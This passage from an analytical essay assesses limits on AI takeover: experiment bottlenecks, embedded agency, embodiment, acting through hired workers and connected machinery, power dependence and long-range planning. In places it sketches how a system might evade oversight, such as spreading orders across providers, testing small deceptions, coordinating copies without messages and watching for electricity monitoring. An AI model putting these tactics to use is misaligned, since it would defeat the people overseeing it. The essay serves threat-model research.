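The last assumption is the most common in practice. It may well be false, because doctors might have withheld the treatment from patients who were too ill to benefit or who were recovering anyway. Dominitz and Manski cite what Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility, which is that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

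The data do not even show whether the treatment works. Suppose half of the untreated patients recovered. By the same reasoning, between 20 and 80 per cent of all patients would have recovered if nobody had been treated. Treating everyone instead of no one could lower the recovery rate by as much as 38 percentage points or raise it by as much as 62. The range of possible effects would still be 100 points wide and include zero if the observed recovery rates were different.

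An experiment can settle the matter. If researchers assign the treatment by lottery and everyone sticks to the assignment, the treated patients differ from the others only by chance. Their recovery rate is a good estimate of what the rate would be if everybody were treated, and a larger trial makes the estimate more precise.

AIXI could still give an answer, because its prior assigns a probability to every possible explanation of the doctors' choices. It could average over these explanations and arrive at, say, 68 per cent. But where the explanations fit the records equally well, their relative probabilities come from the prior, so AIXI's precise figure would rest on an assumption too.

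An unproven assumption can still be useful. Dominitz and Manski discuss an American election poll from May 2024 in which 54.4 per cent of respondents preferred Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of the people approached had responded. Without assumptions, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Yet the final polls before national elections are usually within a few points of the result. An agent that acts on reasonable assumptions will often do well, though it may not know in advance which assumptions will fail.

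Knowledge from elsewhere can also justify an assumption. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* (2023) argues that intelligence lets an agent skip steps only by reusing knowledge it gained elsewhere. If a system found hospital emails showing that 40 per cent of patients missed out because a delivery was late, it could reasonably assume that chance decided which patients those were. A system that has read very widely will find more such links than any one person could.

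Dominitz and Manski go further and doubt that AI built on the current architecture will surpass people at devising credible assumptions, though they allow that some future kind of AI might find an approach people can't yet imagine. Their evidence is that machine learning researchers mostly fill gaps in a dataset by assuming that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. This shows how researchers prepare data, but is weak evidence about what a capable AI agent could do. Such an agent can calculate the range from 42 to 82 per cent as easily as a person can, and then propose a trial.

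Identification problems limit every reasoner with a fixed set of data, so they don't give people an advantage over machines. An agent can still collect a different kind of data. For example, if many people refuse to tell a survey what they earn, a researcher with access to tax records can fill the gap. It therefore matters how quickly a very intelligent system could get the observations it needs.

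### Experiments as a bottleneck

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limits that would apply even to a superintelligent system. The right-hand column of this table relates each to missing knowledge.

| Limit | What it involves | Consequence for an agent that lacks a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Signals can't outrun light, and computing takes energy | It can't gather or process information at unlimited speed |
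| Real time | Nobody can simulate some organisms, economies or weather precisely enough | It has to wait while the real process runs |
| Physical manipulation | Building takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible | It may need to build an instrument before it can measure anything |
| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Knowledge is incomplete and every measurement has finite precision | Its predictions stay uncertain |
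| Complexity theory | Some problems take too much computation | It may be unable to work out facts that its data imply |
| Logic | No program can answer certain questions | It will never answer some questions by calculation |

Genewein and colleagues caution that it is not easy to predict from the list whether superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. The limits on computation, for instance, usually apply to the hardest cases of a problem, and approximate solutions often work well in practice.

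Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, puts the same idea in economic terms in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). In economics, the marginal return to labour or capital is the extra output that one more unit brings while everything else stays the same. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposes asking about the marginal returns to intelligence too, meaning how much being smarter helps with a given task and how soon.

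Amodei names five things that can hold a task back even when intelligence is plentiful: the speed of the outside world, a lack of data, the intrinsic complexity of chaotic systems, the laws of physics, and constraints that people impose, such as the rules for clinical trials. Particle physicists, for example, have many ingenious theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

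A calculation with invented numbers shows how faster thinking brings diminishing returns. Suppose a ten-year research project consists of eight years of thinking and four six-month experiments, each of which depends on the result of the one before. If an AI thinks 100 times as fast as the researchers, the eight years shrink to about a month and the project takes a little over two years. If it thinks 1,000 times as fast, the project ends only 26 days sooner than it would at 100 times. Thinking even faster could save less than three more days, so the only way to save much more time is to change the experiments.

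### Ways around the bottleneck

A more intelligent experimenter can get by with fewer experiments by choosing them better. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations for some effect, and only one is correct. A researcher who tests them one at a time will need about 500 tests on average. Someone who can devise tests that each rule out half of the remaining explanations needs only about 10. Yudkowsky's limit prevents further savings, since a yes-or-no result can't be expected to do better than halve the possibilities. Good judgement can therefore eliminate 98 per cent of the tests in this example, but it can't reduce the number to one or two unless each test yields more than a yes or a no.

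Parallel copies can save more time. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a system, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Suppose each result in the four-experiment project is a yes or a no that determines which experiment comes next. Then 15 experiments might be needed: one in the first round, two in the second, four in the third and eight in the last. A team that runs all 15 at once finishes in six months instead of two years, but it pays for nearly four times as many experiments, most of them unnecessary. The method fails if a later experiment needs something that an earlier one produces, such as a line of cells. It also becomes expensive quickly, because a chain of 20 such experiments would require running more than a million at once.

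Another advantage of copies is that they can share what they learn. Genewein and colleagues list this among the strengths of digital minds, but they note that watching recordings of what others did can be insufficient for learning what one's own actions would cause. The treatment example shows a similar problem. A copy that intervenes in the world and shares the result gives the others information that recordings may lack.

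Simulation can replace some experiments. Engineers already test many designs on computers before they build anything. But exact simulation is often infeasible even when the physical laws are known. Storing the quantum state of just 28 electrons on a coarse grid, with ten points in each direction, would take about 10^84 numbers, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Physicists use approximations instead, which work well for some purposes and poorly for others. A superintelligent system would probably find better approximations, though nobody knows how much better they can get. It would also need data about the particular thing it is simulating. Even a perfect simulator of human bodies could not predict how a particular patient will respond to a drug without measurements of the relevant facts about that patient.

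Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of the obstacles, given time. He pictures AI as a virtual biologist that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots or people, and invents new methods. A new method might, for instance, make it possible to learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. He objects to treating AI as merely a tool for analysing data people have collected.

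His main evidence is the history of biology. He estimates that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress. He thinks that many more talented researchers could make such discoveries ten or more times as often. CRISPR, for example, comes from a bacterial defence system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but they took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He adds that many of these discoveries are independent, so researchers could work on them at the same time.

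The CRISPR case is good evidence that the scientific record contains missed opportunities, but weaker evidence for the tenfold figure, which is Amodei's guess. In hindsight, we notice the fact that mattered and overlook the many others that looked equally promising at the time. A system that reads the whole record may produce a long list of ideas that look as promising as CRISPR did before anyone tried it, and it will then have to test them.

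### Results from 2026

Protein design is a recent test of how far reasoning can replace trials. A small protein of 60 amino acids has about 10^78 possible sequences, so nobody could find a useful one by trying them at random. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) reported that the company's general-purpose models had designed proteins using reasoning and code, and that laboratory tests had found evidence of binding across five targets.

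*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that in the first round GPT-6.2 designed the structures of small proteins meant to bind to the targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and selected candidates for testing. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 bound, or 10.9 per cent. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported 19 per cent, but the comparison is rough unless the targets were equally difficult.

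A success rate of 11 per cent is impressive for reasoning, given the number of possible sequences. But nearly nine out of ten designs chosen using the models still failed, and only laboratory tests showed which. If each design has a 10.9 per cent chance of binding, testing about 26 of them gives a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. A laboratory can test that many in parallel, so the delay need not be long.

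The models did much better when they stayed close to something known. In a second round, they rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies (small antibodies), and 128 of the 182 new sequences (70 per cent) bound. One would expect this pattern if the models infer well near existing data and less well further away.

Failure rates matter most for plans that have to work without any trials. Suppose a plan needs five newly designed proteins to work first time, and each has a 10.9 per cent chance of working. The plan's chance of success is about 1 in 66,000. If the planner can first test 26 versions of each protein, the chance of success rises to about 77 per cent. The vials in *That Alien Message* work at the first attempt, and building tiny machines would be much harder than getting one protein to stick to another. But a future system with a far higher success rate could manage with fewer tests,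 so the 2026 figures don't set a permanent limit.

A laboratory can run only so many tests, even when each is quick. If it can test ten hypotheses a month and AI raises the number it comes up with from ten to fifty, its backlog of untested hypotheses grows by forty a month. Amodei's idea of marginal returns would predict this result when AI makes one stage of research easier and leaves the next unchanged.

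Progress can still speed up while the backlog grows, because a laboratory with more hypotheses can choose the best of them to test. If a tenth of the hypotheses are correct in both cases, the laboratory used to find one correct hypothesis a month on average, and with perfect choices it would now find five. Amodei's claim also covers systems that would direct the experiments and improve the methods, which could increase the number of tests.

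### Which knowledge a takeover would need

A takeover need not involve any new scientific discovery. Coup leaders have seized governments using existing weapons and radio stations. A system that planned to use existing weapons, money and computer networks could learn how they work from textbooks, manuals and news reports, so slow biological experiments would not delay it.

Where such a plan did require experiments, many of them could be fast. A system can look for weaknesses in a piece of software by running a copy, attacking it thousands of times, and learning from each failure in seconds, without anyone outside noticing. Of the abilities on Bostrom's list, the need for experiments therefore probably restricts hacking least. It restricts technology research most, because someone has to build a new weapon or a new kind of machine and test it in the physical world.

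Some of the necessary knowledge is skill, which reading alone may not provide. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that an agent can't become good at most things without practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise on. Learning more from each example would not help, since in most cases there are no examples. On this view, AI will acquire broad superhuman skill only through slow and expensive use in the real world. That would delay a takeover but not rule it out, because a system that companies and governments use every day gets practice through its ordinary work, and what one copy learns can be passed on to the rest.

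An attacker might also need facts about particular people and places, such as a password, the location of a backup, or who would notice an unusual payment. Somebody has usually recorded such facts, but not in public, and general intelligence is a poor substitute for access to them. For example, a random password of ten letters and digits has about 8 × 10^17 possibilities. Reading everything its owner has published leaves them all equally likely, because the password has no correlation with any of it. A system would have to steal the password or persuade someone to reveal it.

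How people would respond to an attempt is harder to find out, because the records leave out cases that nobody detected. Suppose a system is estimating how often large frauds are detected, and it finds 1,000 exposed cases. If another 1,000 went unnoticed, the detection rate is 50 per cent, and if another 9,000 did, it is 10 per cent. The exposed cases could look the same either way, so studying them more closely may not help. This is an identification problem like the one about untreated patients. Random audits can reduce it for some kinds of fraud, since they examine cases that nobody suspects.

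No comparable audit exists for takeover attempts by AI. A system would have to extrapolate from crimes, coups and cyberattacks by people, and Dominitz and Manski count extrapolation from one population to another among the identification problems that data alone can't solve. The system could also try small deceptions first, to learn how closely people are watching, but people would learn something about the system from any deception they noticed.

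## Acting in the physical world without a body

Knowing exactly how a power station works doesn't enable a system to press a button inside it. A high-scoring system would have to obtain a means of physical action, among other missing inputs. People who doubt it could obtain one give three reasons. The first is that the mathematical theory behind the score places the agent outside its world, where nothing can damage it. The second is that understanding physical things may require a body. The third and simplest is that an agent without hands may have no way to carry out physical tasks.

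### The agent outside the game

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, and nothing in the game can damage the player's brain. Similarly, AIXI only receives and sends symbols, and it assumes that it will always choose the next action.

Experience can't correct this assumption, because AIXI's hypotheses include only worlds that a computer could simulate. No computer can run AIXI, so none of those worlds contains a running AIXI. The standard illustration is the anvil problem, in which an AIXI with a robot body drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. It may correctly predict that the anvil will crush a box of electronics, but it can't represent that its own computation happens in that box.

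The score also includes no penalty for computation. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring point out in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an actual agent designed to maximise the score would compute forever and never act. Hutter's AIXItl avoids this by considering only programs of limited length and running time, but it keeps the assumption that the agent is outside the world.

Two games between a pair of robots, Rob and Omega, show what can go wrong when AIXItl controls Rob from a computer inside the game. In the first, Rob carries cargo worth $1 and Omega carries cargo worth $100. Omega will swap only if it can look into Rob's memory and find a simple program there that will certainly hand over Rob's cargo. A short fixed program can set up the memory this way and collect the $100. AIXItl never does this, however long it trains, because it controls only the commands to Rob's body and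 not the rest of the memory it runs in.

In the second game, both robots get 2 points if they cooperate. Rob can get 3 by exploiting Omega, but only after a long calculation that heats up Rob's processor. A wary Omega refuses to cooperate with a hot robot, and then each gets 1 point. Rob would do best to stop calculating for a while, but AIXItl works through a vast number of programs before every move. A system running in a data centre would have a similar problem planning a takeover if the operators were watching its electricity use.

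Any agent able to rewrite or pause itself could win these two games, which makes them fairer than the games one can always invent to punish a particular agent. An AIXItl outside the game could even win the first one by writing the right program for Rob. The Legg-Hutter score covers only agents that their environment can't read, alter or switch off, so a maximal score implies nothing about how well an agent would protect its own hardware.

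### Putting the agent into its world

Orseau and Ring proposed a measure of intelligence without this gap. They first let the environment store the agent's program and memory. In each round the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines which program it actually gets. They then let the environment do the agent's computing too, so that thinking uses up time and space in the same world as everything else. After t − 1 rounds, the value of such an agent is

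V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × (γₜ × u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ))

Here πₜ is the contents of the agent's part of the memory in round t, and the sum runs over all possible contents. ρ is the probability of each possibility, u is a rating of the history so far between 0 and 1, and γₜ is the weight of the round. The formula has no symbol for an action because the world computes everything the agent does. The designers choose only the first program, π₁, which has a maximum length.

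Their example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. One pattern of cells is the agent's "heart", and u is 1 while the heart is intact. Small moving patterns called gliders can destroy it. The best first program keeps the heart intact the longest, so an agent can do well on this measure only by protecting itself.

An environment that contains an agent's code can also treat that agent differently from others. Orseau and Ring note that for any agent there is an environment that always gives that agent 0 and every other agent 1. People who can inspect an AI system's code could similarly treat it worse than other systems, however capable it is.

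Wyeth and Hutter are not convinced that such a general model is a useful theory of intelligence. They studied a smaller change, in which AIXI predicts its own actions by the same method as its observations. They proved that if an adversary picks the actions, this version can fail to learn even a world where the reward repeats the agent's last action. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1 solves the problem in worlds without randomness. Nobody knows whether the agent itself would ever choose the actions that cause the failure.

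Wyeth and Hutter think more highly of reflective oracles, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, applied to AIXI in 2015. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably do, including programs that consult the oracle. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether it is more likely to print 1 than 0, and then does the opposite of the answer. Either fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle therefore answers at random, so the program prints 1 half the time and neither answer is wrong. With this device, the agent's hypotheses can include a world that contains the agent. But the agent still has unlimited computing power, so Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how it would handle self-improvement.

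*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* takes this further with agents that consider whole universes that include themselves, and that predict their own actions along with their observations. This helps copies of an agent cooperate even when each could gain by betraying the other, because each can treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. Copies attempting a takeover could coordinate in this way without sending messages that people might intercept. But the same reasoning can also keep an agent from ever departing from its usual behaviour, because it may treat the departure itself as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

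A more practical proposal is to teach the agent self-protection through experience. Before engineers give it any powerful equipment, they interfere harmlessly with its hardware. The agent works out what it would have chosen at each step and compares this with what its body did. The two differ only when someone interferes, so the agent learns that physical events can corrupt its actions, and it can infer that a falling anvil would do so permanently. It doesn't have to believe that it is a computer, just as people who believed in an immaterial soul still avoided falling anvils. Those people also had pain to guide them, but an agent could get a penalty for damage instead. This argument is informal, and it leaves open whether such an agent would understand the benefit of more computing power.

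The systems that companies build differ from AIXI. Language models learn from text that describes data centres and power cuts, and they predict actions and observations in a single sequence, much like the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. Because AIXI has no self-model, we can't prove that an agent with a maximal score would look after itself, but that is a poor reason to expect a real system to overlook its need for electricity.

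### Whether understanding requires a body

Supporters of embodied cognition hold that thinking depends on having a body that acts in the world. The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world* (2023) gives the example of a paper sandwich wrapper. Because people know how it looks and feels, they know they could scrunch it into a ball and throw it, or cover their hair with it. Nobody could list all such uses in advance. If this knowledge comes from having hands and hair, a system that has only read about wrappers should fail when it needs a use that nobody has described. Chemero (2023) applies the embodiment argument to language models in general in *LLMs differ from human cognition because they are not embodied*, and Neuroscience News quotes him saying that they "don't actually know what the things they say mean".

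Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith go further and argue that no machine will ever have general intelligence. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they wrote that machines can only partially emulate the human "mind-body-continuum", as a forecast partially emulates the weather. The latest version of their argument, in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), rests on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

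Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the opposite with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times the original stake because a few players win enormous amounts, while a typical player has about half a cent left of each dollar. They add that real complex systems are much less regular than this gamble.

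Machine learning fits a model to past data, so its predictions are reliable only if the future resembles the past. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic and keep changing, so no training data can be adequate. They say this applies most of all to practical intelligence, the mostly unconscious skill that guides everyday behaviour, for which they think suitable data could never exist.

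Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book in which they first made this case, replies that if people can cope with hurricanes, they do it with rough computer models, so rough models are good enough. If rough models are not good enough, people can't cope either. He also distinguishes copying a particular brain from building something with the same general abilities. Similarly, a simulation can show how hurricanes behave without predicting where a particular one will land. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that the argument shows at most that artificial general intelligence is impossible in practice with current mathematics.

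Simon's dilemma also applies to takeovers, because a system would only have to cope with a changing world better than its human opponents do. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weaker still against a literal maximal scorer. AIXI's method of prediction doesn't assume that the world is ergodic or that its statistics stay the same, only that the true world is among its hypotheses. Landgrebe and Smith could correctly answer that no real computer can do what AIXI does, but then the question is what real computers can learn.

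Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with about 4,400 words. They asked four models, including GPT-4, the same questions that earlier researchers had asked people, such as how exciting a flower is, or how much one experiences it by smell or by moving one's torso. They then checked whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

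| Type of question | Comparisons | Comparisons with no sign that the model agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

Embodied cognition predicts this pattern. But the models that had also learnt from images, which had no body either, gave answers closer to people's on questions about sight and related questions about touch. The models are also several generations old. And the questions concern what people experience, whereas a system could plan to cover someone's hair with a wrapper without rating the word "wrapper" as people do.

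UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* reports a failure more directly about perception. Researchers showed several leading models a few dots arranged like a person in motion, which even newborn babies recognise as human. Several models didn't see a person, and one described a constellation of stars. When the researchers turned the picture by 20 degrees, even the best models failed. The researchers also think AI lacks an internal sense of its own state, such as fatigue or uncertainty, and so has nothing to keep it from making overconfident mistakes. But they propose fixing this with software signals that track things like confidence and workload, which wouldn't require a biological body or a robot.

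Landgrebe and Smith distrust evidence of progress because models may have seen the test questions during training. They cite a February 2026 audit in which OpenAI examined 138 programming problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed to solve. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems, and models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a bad test doesn't prove that an ability is missing.

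The protein designs in the previous section avoid this difficulty, because no training data could contain the results of laboratory tests that nobody had yet done. A model without a body had designed physical objects, and many of them worked. Proteins are an easy case in one respect, because biologists have recorded them in much more detail than anyone has recorded the feel of a stuck bolt. The evidence suggests that systems without bodies may be clumsy at manual work, but it doesn't suggest that they understand the physical world too poorly to direct others.

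### One program in two bodies

The computer scientist Michael Timothy Bennett objects instead to the score itself. In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (2023), he writes an agent's performance as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is whatever interprets and carries out its instructions, and f₃ is the world, which determines whether the agent succeeds. Changing f₂ can turn success into failure even if the software stays the same. Bennett uses the term "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body, for treating the software as a mind with an intelligence of its own.

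Suppose a program sends the signal 1 whenever a robot has an obstacle on its left. If 1 makes the wheels turn right, the robot avoids the obstacle. If someone swaps two wires so that 1 makes the wheels turn left, the same program steers the robot into the obstacle. Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, concludes that claims about the whole system based on the program alone are pointless. He relies partly on Leike and Hutter's result that the choice of reference machine can make almost any policy appear highly intelligent.

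A defender of the score can answer that a robot with swapped wires is another environment, only slightly more complex than the original. An agent with a very high score must do well in many such environments, so it must be good at discovering what its signals do. It would steer correctly after one or two collisions, unless the first one destroyed it. But learning cannot enable it to lift a box if none of its signals moves an arm.

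Bennett instead describes the agent as part of the world, with a finite "vocabulary" of states that its body can distinguish and bring about. The best policy is the least restrictive one that still gets every known example right. In experiments with binary arithmetic, such policies generalised 110 to 500 per cent better than the simplest ones. The vocabulary limits what any policy can achieve, so Bennett infers that advanced AI will be "safer, but more limited" than theorists have assumed.

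He shows that a limit exists, but not that it is low enough to prevent a takeover. Human bodies impose the same kind of limit. His upper bound also treats both the vocabulary and the policy as things that can be chosen, so a system that acquired new sensors or machines would raise its own limit.

### Substitutes for hands

An AI system can act on the physical world through things that already exist.

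| Substitute | What it offers | Speed | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online services | Messages, computing, orders for goods and parts | Seconds to place an order, days to deliver it | The provider, by closing the account |
| Paid workers | Almost any manual task | Hours to weeks | The worker, an employer or the police |
| Connected machinery | Whatever the machine was built to do | Seconds | The operator, by switching to manual control |
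| Robots | Tasks within the robot's strength and skill | Seconds for existing ones, months or years for new ones | The owner, or anyone who can stop it charging |

An AI system without a body could get a lot done in the physical world through online services, since many people already run businesses from a laptop and never meet their suppliers. A workshop will make a metal part from a drawing it receives by email. A provider can close an account within moments of noticing that something is wrong, but it has to notice first. A system that spread its orders over many providers would lose only a small part of its capacity each time one of them closed its account.

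Software has been able to hire people since at least 2005, when Amazon's Mechanical Turk opened. The service lets a program post small tasks, collect the answers and pay the workers without a person in between. Most of those tasks happen on a screen, but the same arrangement works for collecting a parcel or photographing a building. Leaving aside how a system would pay people and win them over, hiring them solves most of the problem of dexterity, because workers already have physical skills the system lacks, such as freeing a stuck bolt by feel.

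A system that hires people to act for it would have difficulty keeping its plan secret. Suppose each hired task has a 2 per cent chance of being reported as suspicious. A plan with 20 such tasks has about a 67 per cent chance of going unreported, and a plan with 200 has less than 2 per cent. Splitting the work so that nobody sees its purpose lowers the risk per task, but large projects are hard to disguise. Factories usually need permits, and local officials want to know what a factory is for. A system could build on a remote island instead, but it would need a port before it could start building the factory.

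An AI could act through connected machinery without recruiting people. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, made centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed nothing unusual. In December 2015, attackers remotely opened circuit breakers in Ukraine's electricity network and cut off about 225,000 customers. Both attacks did physical harm through software alone. But in Ukraine, crews restored the power within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. Breaking a machine remotely is also much easier than making it do something new. For example, a warehouse system can send staff to any shelf and parcels to any address, but it can't make the warehouse produce weapons.

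Robots could replace the people in all these arrangements if they were versatile enough. Industrial robots repeat the same weld or lift thousands of times in a workplace that engineers have set up for them. To keep an AI system running without people, robots would have to repair overhead power lines, dig up damaged cables, drive lorries, replace failed servers and repair other robots. Each of these jobs involves the kind of surprises that supporters of embodied cognition have in mind, so their objection is strongest here.

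### Power and repairs

Computers can run for years without repairs. If 5 per cent of a data centre's servers failed each year and nobody replaced them, about 60 per cent would still work after ten years. Electricity is a more urgent problem, because backup generators usually run for a few days at most without more fuel, and the grid relies on crews, control rooms and spare parts. An AI system that killed or drove away the people who do this work would soon stop running, unless it had machines to replace them.

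This rules out a sudden takeover in which a system attacks the human workforce it still depends on, but not a takeover in which people keep working. Dictators have held power this way while depending on farmers for food and electricians for power supplies. The workers could bring a dictator down by all stopping at once, but anyone who stops alone is easy to punish or replace. An AI system with copies in many countries would have a similar advantage, because switching off one data centre would achieve little unless the others were switched off too.

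An AI's dependence on human workers would also shrink as robots improved. Suppose that maintaining the power supply, chip factories and transport takes 100 million workers, that one robot can replace one worker, and that 100,000 suitable robots exist at the start. The robots could do all the work after about ten years if their number doubled every year, or after about two and a half years if it doubled every three months. For much of that time, people would still be building the robots and supplying the materials, and they could stop the process if enough of them understood what it was for and agreed to act.

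## Long-range planning under uncertainty and against opponents

A takeover that depended on human workers for years would need a plan that could survive accidents, surprises and resistance over that time. AIXI plans as well as any agent can given its beliefs, but it has unlimited computing power. A real system would have to make such a plan with finite computing power.

### How AIXI plans

AIXI's search through possible futures follows a formula. Let h be the history so far, a an action, and e the agent's next observation, which comes with a reward r. The value of being at h is

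V(h) = max over a of Σ P(e | h, a) × (r + V(h, a, e))

The sum runs over every possible observation, and P is the probability AIXI currently assigns to each. V appears on both sides because the value of a position depends on the positions it can lead to. If there is a last round, one can calculate its values first and then work backwards.

Suppose a lorry driver has to reach a town by one of two mountain roads, and a landslide has blocked one of them. Each road is equally likely to be the blocked one. Arriving is worth 1 and taking the blocked road is worth 0. Phoning the road office lowers the payoff by 0.1 but reveals which road is open. Setting off at once is worth 0.5 on average, phoning and ignoring the answer is worth 0.4, and phoning and taking the open road is worth 0.9. AIXI's formula selects this last plan because it picks a new best action after each observation. AIXI's plan is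 therefore a branching set of instructions that includes a response to everything it might observe.

With ten possible actions and ten possible observations per round, a 20-round plan has 10^40 branches. A computer checking a billion billion branches per second would take about 20,000 times the age of the universe to check them all.

AIXI treats opponents as part of its environment and has no separate method for dealing with them. It predicts their actions the same way it predicts the weather, using hypotheses that fit what they have done so far.

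### Planning with a finite computer

A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so there are about 3 × 10^15 ways to play the next five moves on each side. A computer 1,000 times as fast can look ahead only about one more move by each side. Shortcuts that skip pointless lines of play help, but the best-known one at most doubles how far ahead the computer can search.

A project with ten options a day for 1,000 days has 10^1000 possible courses, too many to check one by one. Chess programs handle a similar problem by estimating how good a position is instead of playing it out to the end. People plan in stages, as when a couple planning a wedding choose a date and a venue before deciding who sits where. An outline with eight stages and ten options for each has only 100 million possible courses, but a stage that looks easy in outline may turn out to be impossible in detail.

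Long plans also give errors more chances to occur. If each step works 99 per cent of the time and one failure ruins the plan, 100 steps succeed only 37 per cent of the time. The picture changes if the planner notices most of its errors and repairs them:

| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

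Over long plans, a system that catches its mistakes can do better than one that makes fewer but doesn't catch them. How easy mistakes are to catch depends on the work. A faulty program often produces an error message within seconds, but a strategist may not find out for months that an ally has stopped trusting it. Checking afterwards doesn't help if the mistake is irreversible.

A planner can also prepare several routes to the same goal. If each of three independent routes has a 40 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 78 per cent. The benefit is smaller against opponents, because a failed attempt can expose the whole plan. If each failure has a 50 per cent chance of doing so, the planner's chance of success falls to about 56 per cent.

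### Chaos and opponents who adapt

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If the errors in a forecast doubled every two days, measurements 1,000 times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because 1,000 is about ten doublings. This limits AIXI too, since better reasoning can't replace measurements that nobody has made.

But a planner doesn't always need a long forecast. A ship that sails 5,000 kilometres on a heading one degree off ends up about 87 kilometres from its destination. If the crew check their position every 100 kilometres and correct the course, the error at the end is less than two kilometres. Similarly, a system could avoid plans that depend on one particular chain of events and keep adjusting the plans it does follow.

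Opponents are harder to plan for than weather because they respond to the plan. Once a bank discovers a fraud, it changes its checks, so a method that worked 20 times may fail on the 21st. Opponents can also be deliberately unpredictable. Suppose an inspector rolls a ten-sided die each night to choose which of ten warehouses to visit. A smuggler who uses one warehouse a night has a 10 per cent chance of being caught each time, however intelligent he is, and about a 96 per cent chance of being caught within 30 nights.

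The smuggler can still bribe the inspector or move the goods by sea. Intelligence helps most where the rules leave room for such alternatives. Most people also don't choose their actions at random, so a system that had studied their habits could often guess what they would do next.

### Evidence from long tasks

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced its main measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Skilled people do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and their times indicate how hard each one is. Models then attempt the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve to the results to find the task length at which success falls to 50 per cent.

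In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 27 hours are human working time, and a model may take much less.

A 50 per cent success rate would be poor for a plan that has to work first time. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) warns that people can't necessarily hand a model every task shorter than its time horizon, since some tasks are worth automating only at 98 per cent reliability or more. If errors occurred at a constant rate, a model with a 27-hour horizon at 50 per cent would have a horizon of about 8.7 hours at 80 per cent and 47 minutes at 98 per cent.

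That gap may not last long. In the FAQ to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, though it doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks. If the horizon at 98 per cent also doubled every 3.6 months, it would grow from 47 minutes to 27 hours in about a year and a half.

The exact time horizons are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human task times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems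 and found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The kind of task involved is a bigger problem for predicting strategic ability. Developers can train models by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, but this is harder when success is vague or takes years to show. METR's researchers identified 16 features that make a task "messy". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* mentions several, including irreversible mistakes, limited resources, and difficulty telling whether one's actions caused a result. These features hinder AI more than people, and a takeover would have nearly all of them. In Kwa and colleagues' data, however, AI was improving about as fast on the messier tasks as on the others.

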